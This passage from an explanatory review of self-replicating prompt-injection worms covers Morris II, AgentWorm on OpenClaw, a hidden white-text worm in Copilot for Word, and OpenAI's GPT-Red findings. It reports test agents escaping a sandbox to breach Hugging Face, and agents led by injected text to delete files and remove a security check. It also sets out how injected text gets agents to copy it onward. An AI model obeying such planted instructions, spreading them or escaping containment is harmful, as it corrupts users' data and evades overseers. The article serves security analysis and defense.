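Because the factors multiply, doubling the number of vulnerable assistants speeds the worm's spread as much as doubling the propagation rate. The attacker can raise the propagation rate by improving the prompt, but not above 100%. If 1% of senders had a vulnerable assistant, even a perfect prompt would produce only one new host every two and a half days.

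The last column also shows how quickly defenders would have to act. An outbreak grows only if each host infects, on average, more than one other before someone removes the worm. At 1% adoption, the worm would have to stay active in a mailbox for 25 to 50 days to spread that far, compared with 6 to 12 hours at full adoption. The faster spread that Cohen and colleagues estimate in their peer-reviewed paper also assumes a network of such assistants.

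The calculation leaves out several things that would slow the worm. Many of the 40 emails would come from the same few colleagues, whom the worm can infect only once, or from newsletters and automated services that have no assistant. Recipients might notice the strange text and report it. The 5–10% rate comes from a store of only 50 emails. In a mailbox of several thousand, the attacker's message would compete with many more emails for a place in the context.

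Uneven adoption could have the opposite effect. If 1% of all senders have a vulnerable assistant but those people all work for the same few companies, the worm could spread quickly inside those companies and hardly at all elsewhere. A company that gives every employee the same automatic assistant would be closer to the bottom row of the table.

### The forecast of two to three years

Cohen and colleagues expected this kind of adoption to come soon. In March 2024 they wrote that AI worms would appear in real products in the next few years and cause significant harm, "maybe even in the next two-three years". They contrasted this with a 1996 paper that had described ransomware long before it was practical. Criminals first needed a widespread internet and then Bitcoin, which arrived in 2009. The researchers gave three reasons why AI worms would not have to wait as long:

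- The necessary infrastructure and knowledge already exist, including cloud AI services and jailbreaking techniques.
- Many companies are building generative AI into cars, smartphones and operating systems.
- Attacks always get better and never get worse.

The first reason shows that someone could build a worm, but not that anyone would want to. The ransomware comparison illustrates the difference, because Bitcoin gave criminals a convenient way to collect ransoms and Morris II has no comparable way to make money. The second reason is the strongest, since the worm's spread depends heavily on the number of vulnerable assistants. But the spread also depends on how companies design these assistants, particularly whether they can send messages without approval. The third reason leaves out improvements in defense. Halstead and Righetti find that major worm attacks became much rarer after 2005,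 as filters and software updates improved.

Counting from publication, the forecast period of two to three years ends between March 2026 and March 2027. Cohen and colleagues did not say exactly what would fulfill the forecast, but their definition of a worm provides most of the criteria. The malware would have to copy itself, spread to new hosts and do something harmful there. To match the forecast, it would also have to spread through language models in real products that process its prompt and pass it on. Neither a prompt injection that steals one user's data nor a conventional worm written with AI's help would qualify.

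A demonstration by researchers on a commercial product would be the hardest case to classify. It would show that a real product was vulnerable, but would not cause the "significant and undesired outcomes" that the paper predicted. It also would not fulfill the forecast as Wired reported it, that such worms would appear "in the wild".

The absence of worms by March 2027 would also be hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues wrote that they hoped their prediction would fail because their warning had worked, so they could credit the warning. Heinemeyer could say that criminals never had a good reason to build a worm. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether companies had made their assistants safer in the meantime or had left them open to an attack that nobody tried.

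## What later research and tests on real products found

In 2026, researchers got self-copying prompts to work in software they had not written, including Microsoft's Copilot for Word and the agent program OpenClaw. Companies had therefore not blocked the attack in these products.

### Worms as one kind of promptware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt and colleagues treat worms as part of a wider class that they call promptware. It covers any text, picture or sound that makes an application's language model carry out an attack with the application's own permissions, so it also includes spyware and the theft of cryptocurrency. They divide such attacks into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security analysts use for conventional break-ins. The text version of Morris II fits these stages as follows:

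| Stage | What happens | In Morris II |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's prompt | The assistant retrieves the attacker's email |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety rules | The role-play passage |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt explores what it has reached | No separate step |
| Persistence | The text stays in a memory or document store | The stored email |
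| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | None |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications or users | The reply to the next correspondent |
| Actions on objective | The attack does its harm | Leaked contact details or spam |

Morris II went through five of the seven stages. According to Brodt and colleagues, attacks on real applications took three years to get from three stages to five, so the laboratory worm was elaborate for early 2024. But it had no command and control, so the attacker could not change what later copies did after sending the email.

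Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents. They count at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Because they picked prominent cases, neither number measures how common such attacks are. One attack used calendar invitations to target Google Assistant and could stream video of the user without permission. Unlike Morris II, it targeted a finished product.

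The stages also give developers several chances to stop an attack. A developer who can't keep a malicious prompt out may still prevent it from staying in memory or reaching other users. Brodt and colleagues expect any particular jailbreak to stop working as companies update their models, and attackers to keep finding new ones.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. People run it on their own machines, where it can execute commands, edit files and send messages on more than 50 platforms. It had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, according to the project's own data. Its agents also interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

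OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in text files and loads them into the model's prompt at the start of every session. In the attack that *AgentWorm* describes, the attacker gets an agent to write the worm into its main instruction file. The agent then runs the payload each time it starts and passes the worm to other agents in shared chats. Morris II could affect a reply only if the assistant's search retrieved an email containing the worm, whereas an infected OpenClaw agent reads the worm in every session.

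The researchers tested three ways of spreading the worm: a link to a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a message containing the worm's full text. They combined these with three payloads. The first collected information about the computer, the second used up its resources, and the third fetched new instructions from the attacker's web address, providing the command and control that Morris II lacked.

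The attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five language models. The add-on worked best, with an 82% success rate, and got past the safety reasoning of every model. In separate tests, the worm spread from agent to agent for up to five hops. It weakened mainly because models reworded the text when they passed it on.

A link or the name of an add-on is much easier to copy than the long passage in Morris II. Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2024 that assistants rephrase their output to break up a worm, but a rephrased message could still contain a working link. But if a worm depends on one web page or add-on, removing that page or add-on stops new infections by that route.

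AgentWorm answers two of the objections to Morris II. The researchers attacked an unmodified public release with its default settings, which let the agent act without asking a person. They then adapted the payloads for Hermes Agent, an independently developed program, and found comparable infection rates.

The network was still artificial because the researchers ran all the agents on isolated private networks. They describe the infection as starting from a single message, but their procedure allows repeated attempts and persuasive follow-up messages if the target does not comply. They also did not establish how often real OpenClaw agents share a chat with strangers' agents, which strongly affects whether an outbreak grows. As a rough illustration, if each attempt to infect another agent has a 63% chance of success, an infected agent that tries to infect two others produces 1.26 new infections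 on average and the outbreak grows, but one with only one other agent to infect produces 0.63 and the outbreak dies out.

OpenClaw already had an optional sandbox that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, and it stopped the attack completely. But none of the publicly available configurations the researchers examined had the controls that would break the cycle of infection. Cautious users may be less likely to publish their configurations, so the true share with these controls could be higher.

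### Worms that cross platforms and survive rewording

AgentWorm's payloads had to be adapted for a second program. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports a worm that crossed between different agent programs over three hops without such changes. Zha and Wang tested three open-source programs in a controlled setting and withheld the programs' names while the developers worked on fixes.

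Zha and Wang wrote a tool that searches a program's source code for files whose contents end up in the model's prompt. It found 31 in the three programs. The programs include 26 of them in the user's message and 5 in the background instructions. The worm was more successful when it arrived in the user's message, which Zha and Wang attribute to models treating that text as a direct order.

Their worm uses files that an agent checks on a schedule to see whether it has work to do. It can therefore become active without an incoming message, while Morris II had to wait for someone to write to its host. Zha and Wang describe the sequence that makes a file dangerous as:

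W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Here W(f) is when an attacker's text gets into file f, R(f) is when the model later reads the file, A is a risky action such as sending a message, and ≺ means "happens before". Morris II follows the same pattern, with the mail store in place of the file. Neither writing nor reading is harmful alone, so a rule that only limits which files an agent may open can miss the attack.

Zha and Wang's defense breaks this sequence by tracking text from outsiders. It stops the model from rereading such text as trusted material and restricts risky actions once the model has read outside text. They prove that no worm can persist and spread through files under these rules, provided the software labels outside text correctly at every step. They report that the defense blocked all their attacks and left ordinary work intact.

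They also dealt with the rewording that had weakened AgentWorm. One language model wrote candidate prompts, another summarized or paraphrased them as a busy agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still spread and carry out its task. This approach threatens defenses that rephrase outputs, as well as detectors that look for long identical passages, such as the Virtual Donkey.

The paper gives little detail about these results. It reports only "High" and "Lower" success when comparing user messages with background instructions, and leaves the detailed measurements to a later version. Withholding the prompts and product names was responsible, but other researchers can't yet check how reliably the worm crosses platforms.

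### A worm in Copilot for Word

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated a worm in Copilot for Word, which can draft a document using other documents as sources. He hid instructions in a source document as small white text on a white background. Word removes color and font size before passing the text to the model, so Copilot read the instructions even though a person would overlook them.

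In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved the financial figures in a report and copied the hidden instructions into the new document. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* explains that this document could infect the next one, even after Måløy had removed the original. The user does not always have to choose the infected file, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) gives the example of a market analysis downloaded from the internet that corrupts one financial report and then others based on it.

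Microsoft treated the matter as a security problem in its own product and tried twice to fix it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| March 31 | Microsoft confirmed the behavior |
| Early April | A new editing feature stopped the original prompt, but a reworded one worked |
| July 14 | Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 |
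| July 15 | Måløy had defeated this fix too, using GPT-5.6 |
| July 28 | Måløy published his findings without the exact prompt |

Måløy waited 144 days before publishing, longer than the usual deadline of 90. The Next Web reported in *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* that the attack still worked then. Unlike Google with Morris II, Microsoft was dealing with an attack on its own finished product, which probably explains much of the difference between the two companies' responses.

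The Word worm also weakens the argument that a person who reviews each message would stop the spread. Morris II left a long, odd passage in plain view, but Måløy's worm hides its instructions, so a user can read the whole draft and miss them. A careful reader might notice that the figures are wrong, but correcting them would not remove the hidden text.

But the worm depends on people more than Morris II does. Someone has to use Copilot to draft or edit a document, and someone has to pass the result on or store it where Copilot will find it. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, calls the attack a full self-replicating worm, which is correct because the hidden prompt copies itself. None of these reports gives a success rate or the number of generations the worm survived, so we don't know how fast it would probably spread in a real company.

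Måløy thinks the problem is hard to fix because a model must read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has influenced it. A separate filter would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. This reasoning applies best to filters that try to understand the text. A simpler program could remove invisible text before Copilot reads it, but this would not stop instructions written in visible text. Checking for copied passages would be difficult in Word, because people often want Copilot to reuse text from a source.

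Måløy also found flaws in Outlook's Copilot, which is closer to the email assistants that Morris II was meant for. Hidden instructions in an outside email could change the times in a calendar summary or insert internal material into a reply to the attacker. That reply would deliver the stolen data to the attacker, which did not happen in the Morris II experiments. The reports do not describe this attack as copying itself. Microsoft has issued a fix that works only if the customer's administrator has turned on a setting that marks outside senders.

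### OpenAI finds the same behavior in its models

OpenAI responded to Morris II in 2024 with a general promise to make its systems more resilient. On September 25, 2026, it published its own examples of what it called self-replicating prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company found the injections on June 27 with GPT-Red, an automated system that attacks OpenAI's models to expose their weaknesses.

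The simplest example closely resembles Morris II. A user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. A hidden passage in the email told the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the entire message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report. The reply therefore carried the hidden passage to its recipient.

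Replying in Spanish is harmless, but the newer prompt's way of copying itself could be hard to block. Morris II used a role-play jailbreak to get the model to repeat its text, while the newer prompt gave an ordinary office reason for quoting an email. Better defenses against jailbreaks, one of the countermeasures proposed in 2024, might therefore miss it. A detector for repeated text would have to distinguish it from normal quotation, which DonkeyRail often failed to do.

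Other examples did more damage in simulation. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In another case, an agent removed a security check from the script used to build a program. A longer attack on the workplace chat service Slack led an agent through a series of messages until it reposted the malicious one. That attack worked on GPT-5.5, the model Microsoft had put into Copilot for Word in July. The email and file attacks used research models based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

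Cross reports that OpenAI published the work because this type of attack was new. Morris II had shown the same basic behavior with GPT-4, one of OpenAI's own models, two and a half years earlier. The automated search is newer. OpenAI gave its attacking model the explicit goal of making the target repeat the injection in a public output, and the model found wordings that worked. An attacker with a similar system would not need to write and test each prompt by hand.

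These tests are less realistic than Måløy's in one respect, because the agents' emails, files and messages were simulated. OpenAI's examples also show one agent reproducing the prompt rather than a chain of agents infecting each other. The company now trains future models on attacks that include self-replication as a goal. This training might reduce the risk in every application that uses the models, but the reports give no results for it yet.

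### AI that breaks into computers

News reports also use "AI worm" for malware in which a language model does the hacking. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, covered a prototype whose makers said it could help the world prepare for AI malware. Page (2026), in *You can't patch your way out of it*, described malware that spreads between devices without human guidance and uses AI for decisions that human hackers usually make. Page added that some experts saw no reason to panic.

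Here the model is the attacker's tool, whereas in Morris II it belongs to the victim. Making email assistants safer would do little against a worm that breaks into computers through other flaws, and such a worm would not fulfill Cohen and colleagues' forecast.

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI security test escaped from their closed environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cross reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions over roughly four and a half days. Although the incident affected a real company's systems, Cross attributes it to an escape from a test, not to outside text steering the agents.

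### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these accounts describes a self-replicating prompt spreading among real users. OpenAI saw no effect of its self-replicating prompts outside the simulated actions. Måløy's worm was a demonstration, and researchers kept the two agent worms in controlled settings.

Attacks with some features of a worm are easier to find in commercial products. On September 24, 2026, the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce, a system of AI agents for customer service and sales. An attacker could use a malicious entry in a contact form to take over an agent and steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by August 19. Cross's account does not describe the attack as copying itself to other agents.

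The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 claimed in the headline of *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词* that AI models might already have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the internet. The article relied on a television interview in which Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, passed on the view of an unnamed laboratory leader. It also cited OpenAI's June finding, but that finding concerned simulated tests, so it does not confirm that models left anything on public websites.

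The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. A worm that fills replies with spam would soon attract complaints, but one that hides in white text and changes a few numbers could go unnoticed for longer. Victims might also mistake the altered numbers for an ordinary AI error.

The security writer Daniel Miessler still treated a prompt-injection worm as a future event in August 2026. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, he imagines attackers who spend months collecting email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts but wait to attack until most people have AI reading their messages. He thinks this could happen in late 2026 or early 2027. The scenario is speculative, but it fits Heinemeyer's view that an attacker could use such a worm only once, which would be a reason to wait until it can reach as many assistants as possible.
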